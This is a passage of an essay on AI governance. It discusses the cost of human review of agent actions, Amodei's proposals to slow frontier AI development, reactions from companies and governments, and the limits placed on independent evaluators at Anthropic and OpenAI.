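The example also assumes that customers mostly choose by price. Competitive pressure depends on how much review adds to the bill. Where triage sends 2 per cent of actions to reviewers, review costs less than a tenth of doing the work by hand. A bookkeeping firm could easily absorb that cost while its competitors still used human bookkeepers. The cost would matter more once they all used agents, because 15 cents per action could then decide a contract. Competition may make review harder to sustain as agents spread, which is a reason to set rules early.

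Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Responding to an essay by Amodei, he agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting AI companies police themselves. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Amodei, its chief executive, is not a neutral judge of how fast everyone should go.

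### The proposals to pace AI development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that Karpf criticises, Amodei (2026) calls on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises his three proposed steps. First, Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, with help from governments where necessary. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expects to be much harder to reach.

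Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

Governments were less receptive to the proposed slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. The companies risked little by supporting a slowdown while governments refused to make it binding. Still, the leading companies' public support for a slower pace weakens the claim that competition between them rules it out.

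#### What evaluators have been able to see

Two months later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei's proposal could still be sincere, since he asked for a coordinated slowdown and nobody had yet agreed to one, but the finding gives no sign that Anthropic was slowing down on its own.

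Competition also limited what the public could learn from the assessment. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the cuts mean outsiders must take much of the assessment on trust.

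On 16 November OpenAI announced its own evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying assessors will receive internal resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

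OpenAI restricts each assessor differently. Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which employees Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce will have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a disinterested critic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible and their work valuable, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

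Evaluators are short of time, like other reviewers. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. OpenAI could have invited more people for longer, so the shortage was at least partly a choice.

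#### From pledges to deadlines

A pacing agreement also needs a measure that rivals can check. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published data in November on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed using it for this purpose. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better. The data describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A company could therefore keep to a limit on perplexity while its agents improved through later training or better tools.

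The first deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public, voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. A company that misses them would not break any law. The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

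Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. He argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Legislation would answer part of Karpf's objection if lawmakers rather than the companies wrote the terms.

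These proposals all concern the developers of the most capable models. They might give everyone else more time to prepare for new agents, but they would not provide a second clerk for a business that pays invoices. Regulating such businesses would also require much less political agreement, because bookkeeping firms compete largely within national markets. One government could require all of them to limit each reviewer's load and publish how many seeded errors their reviewers catch. AI developers compete across borders, so a country that slows its own must either persuade other governments to do the same or accept that foreign rivals may catch up.
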